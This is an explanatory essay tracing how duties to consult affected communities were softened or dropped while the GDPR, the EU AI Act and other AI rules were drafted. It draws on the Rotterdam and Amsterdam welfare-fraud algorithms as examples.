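# Why consultation of affected communities tends to drop out of binding technology rules

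## What a duty to consult is, and how binding it can be

A duty to consult is a legal obligation to ask people for their views before making a decision that will affect them. Such duties are common in planning and environmental law, and legislators have more recently written them into laws on personal data and artificial intelligence. They vary widely in how binding they are. Some require a public body to hold hearings and answer objections in writing, and the body can be sued if it doesn't. Others let the organisation decide whether to consult anyone. For both the EU's main data law and its main AI law, an early draft contained a firmer duty than the adopted text.

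American highway projects are subject to the strong kind of duty. When a US state wants federal money for a road that will take up a good deal of land, its highway agency has to offer a public hearing at a convenient time and place, and give the public early chances to help identify the social, economic and environmental effects. If the federal agency expects significant harm, it issues a draft environmental impact statement (EIS), a study of the likely effects and the alternatives, and allows 45 to 60 days for comments. The final EIS must discuss the substantive comments and the responses to them, and everyone who made such a comment must receive a copy. Opponents then typically have 150 days to go to court. eCFR's *Environmental Impact and Related Procedures* (2025), part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets out these duties. The White House's environmental council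 withdrew its government-wide rules on such reviews in 2025, but the U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026) left the public's role in road projects unchanged.

The Dutch city of Rotterdam had to do much less when it acquired a system to score welfare recipients for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the algorithm, and the city, which pays benefits to some 30,000 people, began using it in 2017, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. The algorithm turned hundreds of details about each person, from address to mental health history to hobbies, into a single risk score. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* reports that recipients had no idea how the city arrived at the score.

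The consultation duties that apply to a system like Rotterdam's are general or weak. Dutch welfare law requires cities to let benefit recipients advise early on policy proposals. Amsterdam's ordinance, the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), requires the city to expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but it covers welfare policy as a whole and contains nothing specific to algorithms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they use, but only "where appropriate". The EU AI Act will require many public bodies to assess how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights, but Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues point out in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* that the article imposing this duty does not mention participation.

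### Who counts as affected, and what consulting them involves

Affected people are those a system or project acts on or harms, whether or not they use it. In Rotterdam, the caseworker used the algorithm and the welfare recipient was affected by it. The harm can also reach people who never dealt with the organisation. Someone who sends a DNA sample to a testing company, for example, exposes relatives too. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) gives that example and argues that lawyers increasingly recognise harms to groups as well as to individuals. In 2021, a US appeals court ruling on Baltimore's aerial surveillance considered the programme's effects on whole neighbourhoods. Groups harmed in this way are usually called "affected communities".

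An impact assessment is a written study of the harm a project or system may do and how to reduce it, made before the work goes ahead. An environmental impact statement for a road is one example. A city can write several assessments without asking anybody outside its offices, and readers can't always tell from the documents alone whether it did. Amsterdam carried out a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics review for Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model it built itself. All three appear in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the system.

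Consultation means asking affected people or their representatives for their views before making a decision. Informing them is weaker because it doesn't invite a response. Requiring their consent goes further than consultation, since a person who withholds it can stop what is proposed, at least in their own case. Sharing the decision with them goes further still.

Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban policy, turned these differences into a ranking in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation at all. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein classed as tokenism, and then partnership, delegated power and citizen control. People on the consultation rung can speak, but lack "the power to insure that their views will be heeded by the powerful." The International Association for Public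 Participation has a similar scale, from "inform" to "empower", but on its scale any level can be the right one, depending on the goal, the time available and how much is at stake.

People can be properly consulted by most standards and still have no power over the decision, as happened in Amsterdam. In late 2021 the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and advocates, which advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own research site, the developers removed potentially discriminatory variables and then ran a live pilot from April to August 2023. The responsible alderman ended the project that November because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination.

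### Four tests of a consultation duty

Since consultation gives no power to decide, its legal weight depends on what the decision-maker must do before and after listening. Four questions bring this out:

- Must the decision-maker consult?
- Must it answer what it hears?
- Must it publish the result?
- Can someone outside enforce the duty?

The highway rules do well on all four, with some limits. The right to sue comes from other federal law, and the 150 days only limit how long people have to use it. The duties are also lighter when less harm is expected. For a road that will probably do no significant harm, the agency need only make a shorter assessment available for 30 days and take comments on it.

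Now imagine a clause about a city that wants to score welfare applicants, and suppose that legislators water it down three times.

| Wording | Must the city consult? | Must it answer? | Must it publish? | Can an outsider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Before first use, the city shall consult the people it will score, respond in writing to their objections and publish its response. Any of them may ask a court to suspend the system until it has done so." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
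| "The city shall, where appropriate, consult the people it will score." | Only if it finds this appropriate | No | No | Only by attacking that finding |
| "The city may consult the people it will score." | No | No | No | No |
| (No clause) | No | No | No | No |

A reluctant city can weaken even the most strongly worded duty to consult. It can hold the meeting on a weekday morning, which is why the highway rules require a convenient time and place, and why the state must send a transcript of each hearing to the federal agency. It can also respond to comments without changing its plans. When the US transport agencies finalised their environmental rules in 2026, they had received 1,991 comments, 244 of them unique. They published summaries with a response to each, and answered many proposals by saying they were outside the scope of the exercise. Still, anyone can read and dispute such a response,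 and the city in the invented clause cannot switch its system on until it has given one.

Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" make a duty to consult soft, meaning that the party it binds can decide that it does not apply. A city that is reluctant to consult can write a short memo saying that consultation would be costly or would help fraudsters, and then proceed without it. A regulator could still find the memo unreasonable, so the word "shall" keeps some force. But someone has to learn of the memo first, and the clause does not require the city to publish it.

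If a rule says a public body "may" consult, not even the memo is required. Most public bodies can already consult whomever they like, so the clause adds little beyond encouragement. About its only practical effect is that a willing official can cite it when a colleague objects to the expense.

### How the wording of an EU law changes

Most of the relevant softening happened in EU law, where drafts follow a fixed sequence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The directly elected Parliament adopts its position, usually a long list of amendments. The Council, where the national governments sit, settles its own version, called a "general approach" when ministers agree on it before Parliament has formally voted. Negotiators from all three institutions then reconcile the texts in private meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council vote on the outcome.

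This can take years or months. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final version came out in July 2024 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). A set of amendments to it, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was proposed in November 2025, reached political agreement in May 2026 and entered into force that July (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*, 2026). The Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's general approach are public, but the trilogue bargaining mostly is not, so a sentence that Parliament backed can be removed there without public explanation.

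A duty to consult can also end up in a different part of the law. An EU regulation opens with recitals, which are numbered paragraphs giving the reasons for it, and the binding rules follow in the articles. In the Omnibus text that the Council of the EU (2026) released, 47 recitals come before the words "HAVE ADOPTED THIS REGULATION" and the articles come after. The recitals use "should" for what the Commission is to do, and the articles use "shall".

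Suppose the trilogue moves the invented clause into a recital, so that it reads "Cities should consult the people they score." It now fails all four tests. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but a recital cannot create an obligation that no article contains. Ullstein and colleagues note that recitals sometimes serve as a non-binding compromise where the parties could not agree. The AI Act followed this pattern, and the involvement of affected groups survived in recital 96.

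### Two reasons for consulting

How much this matters depends on what consultation is for. Kaminski and Malgieri list several motives behind the recent laws, including democratic participation, racial justice, better design and risk management. Most of these rest on two reasons. Affected people may reveal harms that experts miss, and they may have a right to be heard on decisions about their own lives even if they reveal none.

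Amsterdam used both expert review and consultation of affected people for Smart Check, its model for flagging possible welfare fraud. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the model, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Participation Council objected to, among other things, using year of birth as a sign of possible fraud, and the city removed age from the model. This is some evidence that affected people notice problems, although the analysts might have dropped age anyway. The council did not catch a bias by nationality, which had to be measured by testing the model on data. When the analysts ran the initial model in May 2022, they found it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with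 a Western one.

In its other main objection, the council wrote that only about 3% of welfare applications are fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate. The city presumably knew the figure, but the council was judging how much intrusion a small amount of fraud can justify. The people who would bear the intrusion have a claim to make that judgement, even if experts have already listed every risk.

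The two reasons support different laws. If consultation is only meant to find harms, a qualifier that lets an organisation skip a public meeting is defensible where a good bias test would find as much. If people have a right to be heard, a clause that lets the organisation skip them defeats the purpose, however good the test. Kaminski and Malgieri think confused aims have shaped the existing rules. Campaigners for community control and advocates of corporate risk management both ended up asking for participation, and the result has tended towards "softer interventions rather than mandates".

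### What the evidence can establish

The right to be heard is mostly a matter for moral and political argument. Researchers have used several kinds of evidence to study the factual questions of whether consultation reveals harms and what happens to the duty to consult as rules are made.

Drafting records are the proposals, amendments and adopted texts of a law. They can show at which stage a sentence was removed, and often which institution wanted it removed. They seldom give the reason, and they do not show what organisations do once the law applies.

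Researchers read impact assessments and interview the people who write them. Interviews can reveal motives that no document records, such as fear of bad publicity. But the organisations willing to talk are probably not the worst ones, and consultation may have taken place even if an assessment doesn't mention it.

Before-and-after studies compare a plan before the public commented with the decision that followed. Environmental law suits this method because the agency has to publish both a draft and a final statement. But these studies can't easily show what caused a change. Amsterdam dropped age from its model after the council complained, but this also came after a national scandal in which the Dutch government, using an algorithm to detect childcare-benefit fraud, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The complaint, the scandal or both could have prompted the change.

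Experiments can test cause directly, because a researcher can randomly assign people to different groups, or to different ways of being asked, and count the risks each one names. They are less realistic, though, since participants are usually reacting to a description of a system that will never score them.

Surveys reach far more people and can establish that, say, benefit recipients and software engineers worry about different things. To learn whether a survey has found a harm the experts missed, someone still has to compare the answers with the experts' list.

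## How the duty was weakened in EU data protection law

The European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR required an organisation planning a risky use of personal data to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Under Article 33(4), the organisation "shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives" on its plans. Data subjects are the people the data describes. The regulation that the EU adopted in 2016 keeps this duty in Article 35(9) but adds the words "Where appropriate" at the start.

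In between, Parliament deleted the clause in March 2014, and the Council kept it in June 2015. A month later the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that advises the EU on data protection law, suggested adding "Where possible". The EDPS's *Annex to Opinion 3/2015* (2015) shows all these versions in parallel columns. The table below adds the final wording and applies the four tests to each version.

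| Version | Wording | Must the controller consult? | Must it answer? | Must it publish? | Can an outsider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, January 2012 | "shall seek the views" | Yes, within two limits | No | No | Yes, through the regulator |
| Parliament, March 2014 | (Clause deleted) | No | No | No | No |
| Council, June 2015 | "shall seek the views" | Yes, within two limits | No | No | Yes, through the regulator |
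| EDPS, July 2015 | "Where possible … shall seek the views" | Unless it is impossible, within two limits | No | No | Only by showing that it was possible |
| Adopted text, 2016 | "Where appropriate … shall seek the views" | Only if appropriate, within two limits | No | No | Only by showing that it was appropriate |

No version of the duty required the controller to respond to the views it received or to publish anything. Even the Commission's draft was much weaker than the American highway rules, and the institutions argued only about whether the controller had to seek views at all.

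### What the Commission's clause required

The 2012 wording gave the controller a lot of discretion. It set no method, no minimum number of people and no period for replies, so a short survey or a letter to a trade union might have been enough. The controller could also ask either people directly or their representatives, and the clause did not define who counts as a representative.

The clause also covered fewer people than the assessment did. The preceding paragraph required the assessment to take account of the rights and interests of data subjects "and other persons concerned", but the controller had to seek views only from data subjects. A company planning to analyse customers' DNA would have had to consider the customers' relatives but would not have had to ask for their views.

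Consultation also had to be "without prejudice" to the protection of commercial or public interests, or to the security of the data processing, meaning that it must not damage them. A bank could refuse to describe an unreleased product that competitors might copy. A city could withhold which details raise a welfare recipient's fraud score, since a fraudster could use the information.

The limits can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, they restrict what the controller has to reveal, but it must still ask for people's views. The city, for example, could ask recipients whether it should use their mental health history without telling them how heavily the algorithm weighs it. On the broad reading, a controller could skip consultation whenever the existence of a project was sensitive. The narrow reading seems better, because the sentence's main instruction is to seek views. But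 the controller makes the first judgement, and it has an interest in the broad reading. Every version that kept the clause kept both limits.

### Parliament's deletion

Much of Parliament's position on the GDPR fits its reputation as the EU institution most protective of individual rights. Its proposed impact assessment was far more detailed than the Commission's. The assessment had to cover the data from collection to deletion, justify the processing as necessary and proportionate, and examine whether the system might build in or reinforce discrimination. The controller would have to check at least every two years that it was doing what the assessment described. For profiling with legal effects, Parliament also wanted a human to assess the case and explain the decision.

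Yet the same position contained no duty to consult the people concerned. The EDPS's annex shows the deletion but gives no reason for it. Members of Parliament usually propose such changes in committee, sometimes with a short written justification, so the committee's papers are the most likely place to find a reason. The list of documents in *General Data Protection Regulation*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, includes the text that the civil liberties committee approved in October 2013, five months before the full Parliament adopted its position.

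In its position, Parliament deleted the last four paragraphs of the article together. One was the consultation clause, and two others gave the Commission power to write more detailed rules on assessments. The Council deleted those two as well. Parliament may therefore have removed the consultation clause as part of a general rewrite of the article. But it also added pages of new requirements to the same article and could easily have included one on consultation.

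Another possibility is that Parliament preferred to rely on the organisation's own experts. Instead of consulting affected people during the assessment, its text required the controller to involve its data protection officer, an employee or contractor who monitors compliance. Parliament made a similar change to a neighbouring article, "prior consultation", which requires controllers to consult the regulator before starting especially risky processing. Under Parliament's version, a controller that had a data protection officer would consult the officer instead.

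Parliament does not seem to have objected to participation in general, since it wanted corporate groups to involve employee representatives in drafting their internal rules for sending data abroad. BusinessEurope (2015), the main European employers' federation, called that proposal "unworkable" and asked negotiators to delete it.

Business pressure is a plausible explanation for the deletion, since companies lobbied hard on the GDPR. EDRi's list includes a December 2011 blog post on American lobbying against the draft, which the Commission published a month later. But BusinessEurope's September 2015 paper is weak evidence that employers cared about this clause. It came a year and a half after Parliament's vote, and its section on impact assessments does not mention asking data subjects. BusinessEurope praises the Council's approach to those assessments, which still included the duty to seek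 views. Its complaint about "consultation" is that companies might have to wait six to ten weeks for a regulator's advice. It also quotes a Polish estimate that the documentation requirements in Parliament's committee text would cost a business at least €15,000 over two years. BusinessEurope may still have disliked the clause while praising the Council's general approach, and other lobbyists may have attacked it earlier.

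### The Council kept the clause but narrowed the assessment

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), a clean text dated 11 June, contains the sentence in full, with "shall" and no qualifier. Ministers agreed their general approach four days later. The Council's version is easy to misread in the EDPS's comparison table, which strikes through text that the Council removed. In a copy without that formatting, deleted and surviving sentences would look the same.

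The Czech Republic and France considered the clause "a completely impractical obligation", according to a footnote to the sentence. Ireland entered a reservation, meaning that it was not yet ready to accept the text, so at least three of the 28 governments had doubts. The Czech and French objection is the clearest in the drafting record, and it came from members of the institution that kept the duty. The footnote doesn't explain why they thought the clause impractical. One plausible reason is that a social network or a tax authority may hold data on millions of people, with no obvious body to speak for them.

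The governments' worries about cost had more effect on when a controller needed an assessment. A 2014 note from the Council of the EU listed the need to cut compliance costs by "sharpening the risk-based approach" among the unsolved problems in this part of the regulation. The Commission had wanted assessments for processing likely to present "specific risks", and the Council changed this to "high" risk. It also removed large files on children from the list of cases that always needed an assessment, although Hungary asked for children's data to be put back. France, Romania and the United Kingdom still warned of considerable administrative burdens.

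These changes also affected consultation, because the duty to seek views was part of the assessment. A company whose project fell below the new threshold would have no assessment to do and so, in practice, no occasion to consult. The wording "shall seek the views" did not change, but it probably applied to fewer projects.

A welfare-scoring system like Rotterdam's would normally have stayed above the threshold, since the Council's list included extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects. But public bodies could skip the assessment if a law already regulated the specific processing, unless their government required one. The Commission's narrower version of this exemption explicitly covered the consultation clause, while the Council's covered only the three paragraphs before that clause. Read literally, the Council's text might have required a city to seek people's views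 on processing it didn't have to assess. This looks more like a drafting mistake than a deliberate protection, but a lawyer could argue for the literal reading.

### From "where possible" to "where appropriate"

The three institutions began their closed negotiations on 24 June 2015, and EDRi's calendar scheduled the chapter with this clause for September. By early December, the sentence in the negotiators' draft began with "Where appropriate", and those words stayed in the law.

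The result is about halfway between the positions of the two lawmakers. The Council wanted a duty and Parliament's text had none, so a duty with a qualifier was an easy compromise. This is an inference from the texts, since the public record does not show who proposed the qualifier or what anyone gave up for it. Parliament did get other things it wanted in the article, including a requirement that the final assessment cover necessity and proportionality, the question on which Amsterdam's Participation Council challenged the city's fraud model. The negotiators softened Parliament's fixed two-year check much as they softened the consultation clause. The controller must review its processing "where necessary", and at least when the risk changes.

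In these texts, the first qualifier came from the EDPS, a data protection authority. Its wording, "where possible", would have bound controllers more tightly than the final "where appropriate". Whether consultation is possible is mostly a question of fact. A city has the addresses of its welfare recipients and can write to them, so it would struggle to show that consulting them was impossible. "Where appropriate" invites a judgement about whether consultation is worthwhile, so the same city could argue that recipients would have little to add to a technical assessment, or that the project was too urgent.

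"Where possible" would have been enough to answer the Czech and French complaint, because it would have excused a controller that could not reach people. "Where appropriate" is broader and also excuses controllers that could reach people but see little point in it. The negotiators did not need the broader phrase to protect trade secrets, fraud controls or security, which the two limits already covered. A lawyer would therefore expect it to add some further ground for not consulting, such as cost or limited usefulness.

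A regulator or court can still overrule a controller that skipped consultation, because Article 35(9) requires it "where appropriate" rather than "where the controller considers it appropriate". But the article gives no criteria for judging when consultation is appropriate, though the number of people affected, the seriousness of the harm or how easily the controller could reach them could reasonably count.

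Article 35(9) also does not require controllers to record why they consulted nobody. The GDPR does require them to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a regulator that asks for the reasons can reasonably expect an answer. But the regulator may never see the case, because a controller must send its assessment to the regulator in advance only if it concludes that a high risk would remain without further measures. A city that decides its safeguards are good enough does not have to submit its assessment.

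## How the duty left the articles of the EU AI Act and softened in other AI rules

The Commission and Parliament reversed their GDPR positions when drafting the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the GDPR duty to seek people's views on data processing, but its April 2021 AI proposal gave deployers no such duty. Parliament had voted to delete the GDPR duty, but in June 2023 it added a consultation duty to the draft AI Act. The negotiators' draft no longer contained that duty by 24 November 2023, and the adopted law only suggests consultation, in a recital.

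The Commission's proposal required deployers, which it called "users", to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. It did not require them to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The closest provision was a reminder to use the provider's information when carrying out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A city scoring welfare recipients would therefore have had to consult them only where the GDPR already required it. The proposal mentioned stakeholder participation only as something companies could commit to in voluntary codes of conduct. The Council's general approach, adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022, did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) either.

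### Parliament's Article 29a

The amendments that the European Parliament (2023) adopted on 14 June introduced the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as a new Article 29a. Deployers of high-risk systems, except those used in critical infrastructure, would have had to complete one before first using the system. They would have had to list the groups likely to be affected, the foreseeable effects on their rights and the specific risks to marginalised people, and draw up a detailed plan to reduce the harm. A deployer that could not find such a plan would have had to refrain from using the system and inform the regulator.

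Paragraph 4 required the deployer, while preparing the assessment, to notify the regulator and "relevant stakeholders" and to involve, "to best extent possible", representatives of the people or groups likely to be affected. Its examples were equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions) and data protection agencies. The deployer had to give these bodies six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) were exempt but could follow the procedure voluntarily. Public authorities could also be excused when they used a system under an emergency derogation from the Act's normal checks.

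The qualifier "to best extent possible" is fairly tight. It limits how thoroughly a deployer must involve people but gives the deployer little room to decide that involving them is not worthwhile. It is therefore closer to the "where possible" that the EDPS suggested for the GDPR than to the "where appropriate" that became law. The six-week period also made the duty easier to check, because a regulator could ask for the letters and count the days. American highway agencies must allow 45 to 60 days for comments on a draft EIS, so Parliament's 42 days were close to an established standard.

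The clause still had gaps. The deployer had to involve representatives of the groups it had identified as affected, so a group it overlooked would not be consulted. That is a serious flaw if consultation is meant to find harms the deployer has missed. Most of the bodies named as examples also represented the public in general, so a city could have written to the data protection authority and the equality body without contacting any organisation of welfare recipients, though the list was open-ended and the regulator might have objected. The deployer did not have to reply to what it heard.

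The exemption for small firms mattered more than it may seem, since most EU companies are SMEs and a small lender can still refuse credit to many people. In September 2023 the Council's presidency proposed dropping a different small-firm exemption, which covered AI systems that score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It argued in a Council note that the effect of such systems on fundamental rights did not depend on the size of the company. The same argument applies to consultation. Parliament's exemption would not have excused a city like Rotterdam from consultation, however, because a city is not an SME.

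Parliament gave workers a stronger right in a separate amendment. It required employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" before using a high-risk system in the workplace, following the EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees. This went beyond asking for views, but an employer could still proceed without an agreement.

### The presidency's "light version"

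Negotiations between Parliament and the Council of the EU began on the day Parliament voted. By late September they had provisionally settled many articles, but not Article 29a, which was also not among the three disputed topics scheduled for the October meeting. The topic became prominent in a Council note dated 24 November 2023. Ahead of the final round on 6 December, the Spanish presidency used the note to ask national governments how far they would compromise.

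The presidency told the governments that it was "absolutely necessary" to accept some form of FRIA to get an overall deal with Parliament. It wanted the obligation to be "relatively light and easy to comply with". To that end it proposed several changes:

- Only public bodies and private providers of services of general interest would have to do the assessment.
- They would assess only what other legal duties, such as the DPIA, did not already cover.
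- They would rely on the provider's work and concentrate on the risks that remained.
- Public-sector users might not have to hold a six-week consultation. They could instead notify the regulator of the results on a standard form.

The last change replaced consultation with notification. Under Parliament's text, representatives of affected groups could have raised objections while the deployer was still writing the assessment. Under the changed text, the deployer notifies a public authority once the assessment is complete and does not have to tell the people being scored about the notification.

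The presidency described this as relief for "public-sector users", but the wording attached to the note removed the consultation duty for every deployer. The difference was small in practice because the narrower scope had already exempted most private companies from the FRIA. The deployers still covered were mainly public bodies such as welfare offices, which often have the most power over the people they assess. The same draft also dropped the duty not to use a system if the deployer had no plan to reduce its risks.

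The same document removed workers' right to be consulted. The draft now required employers to "inform" workers' representatives and the affected workers, and the presidency marked this row as ready for confirmation. The loss may matter less than it seems, because the 2002 directive and national labour law still require consultation on some workplace changes. Welfare recipients have no comparable body of law to rely on.

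The note's reason for dropping the six-week consultation is the burden on those who would have to hold it. The note contains no argument that consultation fails to find harms or that representatives would be hard to identify. By contrast, the Czech and French governments had called the GDPR clause impractical.

The presidency had consulted the governments between 9 and 23 November, in meetings and through written questionnaires, but it did not report whether any of them objected to the consultation duty. It may have been passing on a demand or anticipating one. The note also does not record how Parliament's negotiators responded.

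The consultation paragraph was missing from two columns of the negotiating table, the one with the draft agreement that the two sides had worked on and the one with the presidency's new compromise. The draft agreement put several other parts of the article in square brackets to show that they remained unsettled, including a check that the system complied with fundamental rights law, but it left out consultation entirely. Parliament's staff may have stopped pressing for it before the presidency put the question to the governments. Or they may have been saving it for the final meeting, since the whole article was still marked for a political decision.

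The presidency also described the FRIA as closely connected to the list of banned AI practices and the exceptions for police, where the governments had very little flexibility. Parliament may have given up consultation to gain more on those points or to secure the FRIA itself, but the note does not show that either trade took place.

### Article 27 and recital 96

Article 27 of the adopted law contains the FRIA and covers somewhat more deployers than the presidency had proposed. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, it applies to bodies governed by public law, private entities providing public services, and deployers of the credit-scoring and life and health insurance systems listed in an annex. In the last weeks, Parliament therefore regained some of the FRIA's scope but no consultation requirement. The deployer must describe the affected groups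 and the specific risks to them, but need not consult them.

What remains of the duty is in Recital 96. In the wording quoted in *Article 27*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations. Consultation is optional because the sentence is in a recital rather than an article, uses the verb "could", and applies only "where appropriate".

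Parliament's clause called for representatives to contribute to the assessment, while the recital also provides for them to help design the measures to be taken if the risks materialise. But the recital gives a narrower purpose for involving stakeholders, which is "to collect relevant information", so a deployer that believes it already has the information has no reason to consult them.

| Version | Wording on consulting affected groups | Must the deployer consult? | Must it answer? | Must it publish? | Can an outsider enforce it? |
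|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission 2021 and Council 2022 | (None) | No | No | No | No |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "shall, to best extent possible, involve representatives" | Yes, unless it is an SME | No | A summary of the assessment, if it is a public authority | Yes, through the regulator |
| Presidency draft, November 2023 | (None) | No | No | Not under the FRIA article itself | No |
| Adopted Article 27, 2024 | (None) | No | No | A summary of the assessment in an EU database, if it is a public authority (not open to the public for law enforcement and migration) | No |
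| Adopted recital 96, 2024 | "could involve relevant stakeholders" | No | No | No | No |

A lawyer could argue that Article 27 sometimes requires consultation by implication. The deployer must identify specific risks to the groups concerned, and a city that has never spoken to benefit recipients may be unable to do this properly. Recital 96 supports the argument a little, because it describes representatives as a source of the information the assessment needs. The drafting history weakens it, because lawmakers considered an express duty and left it out. A regulator seems more likely to fault an assessment for missing an obvious risk than for failing to ask anyone about it.

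The GDPR's clause still applies. A city that scores people with AI will normally process their personal data, so it will usually need a DPIA as well and must seek their views where appropriate. That qualified duty, which dates from 2016, remains the strongest consultation right a welfare recipient has in either law.

### Participation elsewhere in the Act

Ullstein and colleagues checked whether Recital 96 was an isolated compromise by searching all 180 of the Act's recitals for fifteen terms, such as "stakeholder", "consult" and "vulnerable". The search returned 101 recitals, most of which used the words in an unrelated sense. The researchers kept the twelve that described participation between a provider or deployer and the people who use the system or are subject to it, and that named either a practical mechanism or specific groups. They also read the 79 recitals the search had not returned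 and found no more that qualified.

Eight of the twelve recitals suggest informing people, for example that they are dealing with an AI system. Five, including one of those eight, go further and suggest consulting or involving people. The researchers compared each of the five with the article it relates to.

| Recital | Subject | What the recital suggests | What the related article requires |
|---|---|---|---|
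| 27 | Ethical principles | Developing and using AI in a way that includes diverse actors | Representative data (Article 10), with no mention of participation |
| 65 | Risk management by providers | Involving experts and external stakeholders "when relevant" | A risk management system (Article 9), with no mention of participation |
| 96 | FRIA | Involving stakeholders where appropriate | An assessment (Article 27), with no mention of participation |
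| 141 | Testing in real-world conditions | People taking part in tests | Informed consent and protection of vulnerable test subjects (Article 60) |
| 165 | Codes of conduct | Involving stakeholders, as appropriate | Codes that may promote stakeholder participation in design (Article 95), all voluntary |

Article 95 is the only article that explicitly calls for stakeholder participation in AI systems, and it covers voluntary codes, which companies can ignore. The Commission's 2021 proposal treated the subject in roughly the same way.

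Duties to inform people survived better than duties to consult them. The articles require providers and deployers to tell people when they are interacting with certain AI systems, and require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Negotiators changed the workers' clause from consulting to informing. An organisation can more easily show that it sent a notice than that it listened, and sending a notice doesn't delay a project by six weeks, as a consultation could.

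The count of five recitals may be too high, because Recital 141 concerns people who take part in tests as subjects, and these people have not necessarily been asked what they think of the system. On the other hand, the study deliberately left out participation in running the Act itself, such as the advisory forum that gives the Commission outside advice. Because it started from recitals, the study could also have missed an article on participation that no recital explains. That seems unlikely for high-risk systems, because the researchers also read the articles on the obligations of providers and deployers.

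In those articles they found 29 passages where participation could help an organisation comply, though none requires it. Affected people could help decide which risks are foreseeable, for example, or whether the training data represents them. But a reluctant deployer can comply on paper without involving them, provided that the assessment covers the required points.

### Qualified wording outside the EU

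Rules elsewhere use similar qualifiers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It describes organisations consulting affected communities when they assess a system, but only as necessary given their risk tolerance. Under this wording, a company with a high tolerance for risk has less need to consult, even when other people would bear the harm. Ullstein and colleagues regard the framework as a larger push for stakeholder engagement that creates no binding incentive.

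California went further by making risk assessments compulsory for many businesses that process personal data in risky ways. The state's privacy regulations, which took effect in 2026, require a business to involve the employees who work on the processing in the assessment. It may also involve outsiders, such as consumers or groups that represent them, but doesn't have to. A regulator can therefore penalise a business for skipping the assessment but not for leaving consumers out of it.

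The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention binds states, which must adopt measures for managing AI risks. These measures should consider, "where appropriate", the perspectives of relevant stakeholders, especially those of people whose rights may be affected. One country that ratifies the convention could implement this with a strict national duty to consult, and another with a much weaker one.

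These three texts use qualified wording, but that alone does not show that a stronger duty was dropped during drafting, as one was from the AI Act.

American federal policy has used firmer language, but none of it is now binding. Ullstein and colleagues point to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in several versions since 2019, which would require developers to "meaningfully consult" relevant stakeholders in their impact assessments. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told federal agencies to engage with affected communities to prevent discrimination, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. A president can revoke an executive order immediately, without the drafting compromises that weakened the European texts.

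### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU began to amend the AI Act before the FRIA duty took effect for deployers, which was originally due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the FRIA, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems embedded in products now apply from August 2028. The Act does not yet require a city that buys a fraud-scoring system to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

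Certain deployers must still do the assessment before using the system and update it when the facts change. Fazlioglu lists "greater allowances" for these assessments among the Omnibus's reforms, along with relief for mid-sized companies. This moves towards a lighter duty, and the argument for it resembles the one the Spanish presidency made in 2023.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty to make staff competent in using AI, in a way that resembles the history of the consultation clauses. The original Act required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the agreed text, which the Council of the EU released in May 2026, they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The recital explaining the change cites the compliance burden, particularly on smaller companies.

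Accounts of the consultation on the Omnibus differ. Its second recital states that "consultations of stakeholders" revealed the need for measures to make compliance easier. In *AI Omnibus*, ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civil society law, complains that lawmakers made substantive changes "without a proper impact assessment and public consultations". Both statements could be true, because the recital does not identify the stakeholders, and organisations that must comply with a law are stakeholders too. More than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They pointed mainly to missing guidance and technical standards, a real difficulty because companies could not easily prepare for requirements that had not been spelled out. The people these systems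 would score had an interest in avoiding a delay, and the recital does not show whether anyone consulted them.

The FRIA template is still a draft. In April 2025, the European network of national human rights institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) urged the Commission to hold a public consultation on it, arguing that engaging stakeholders is "essential" to carrying out a FRIA and that early advice from human rights bodies could make the process cheaper. The Commission opened a consultation on 16 November 2026, and anyone can comment until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

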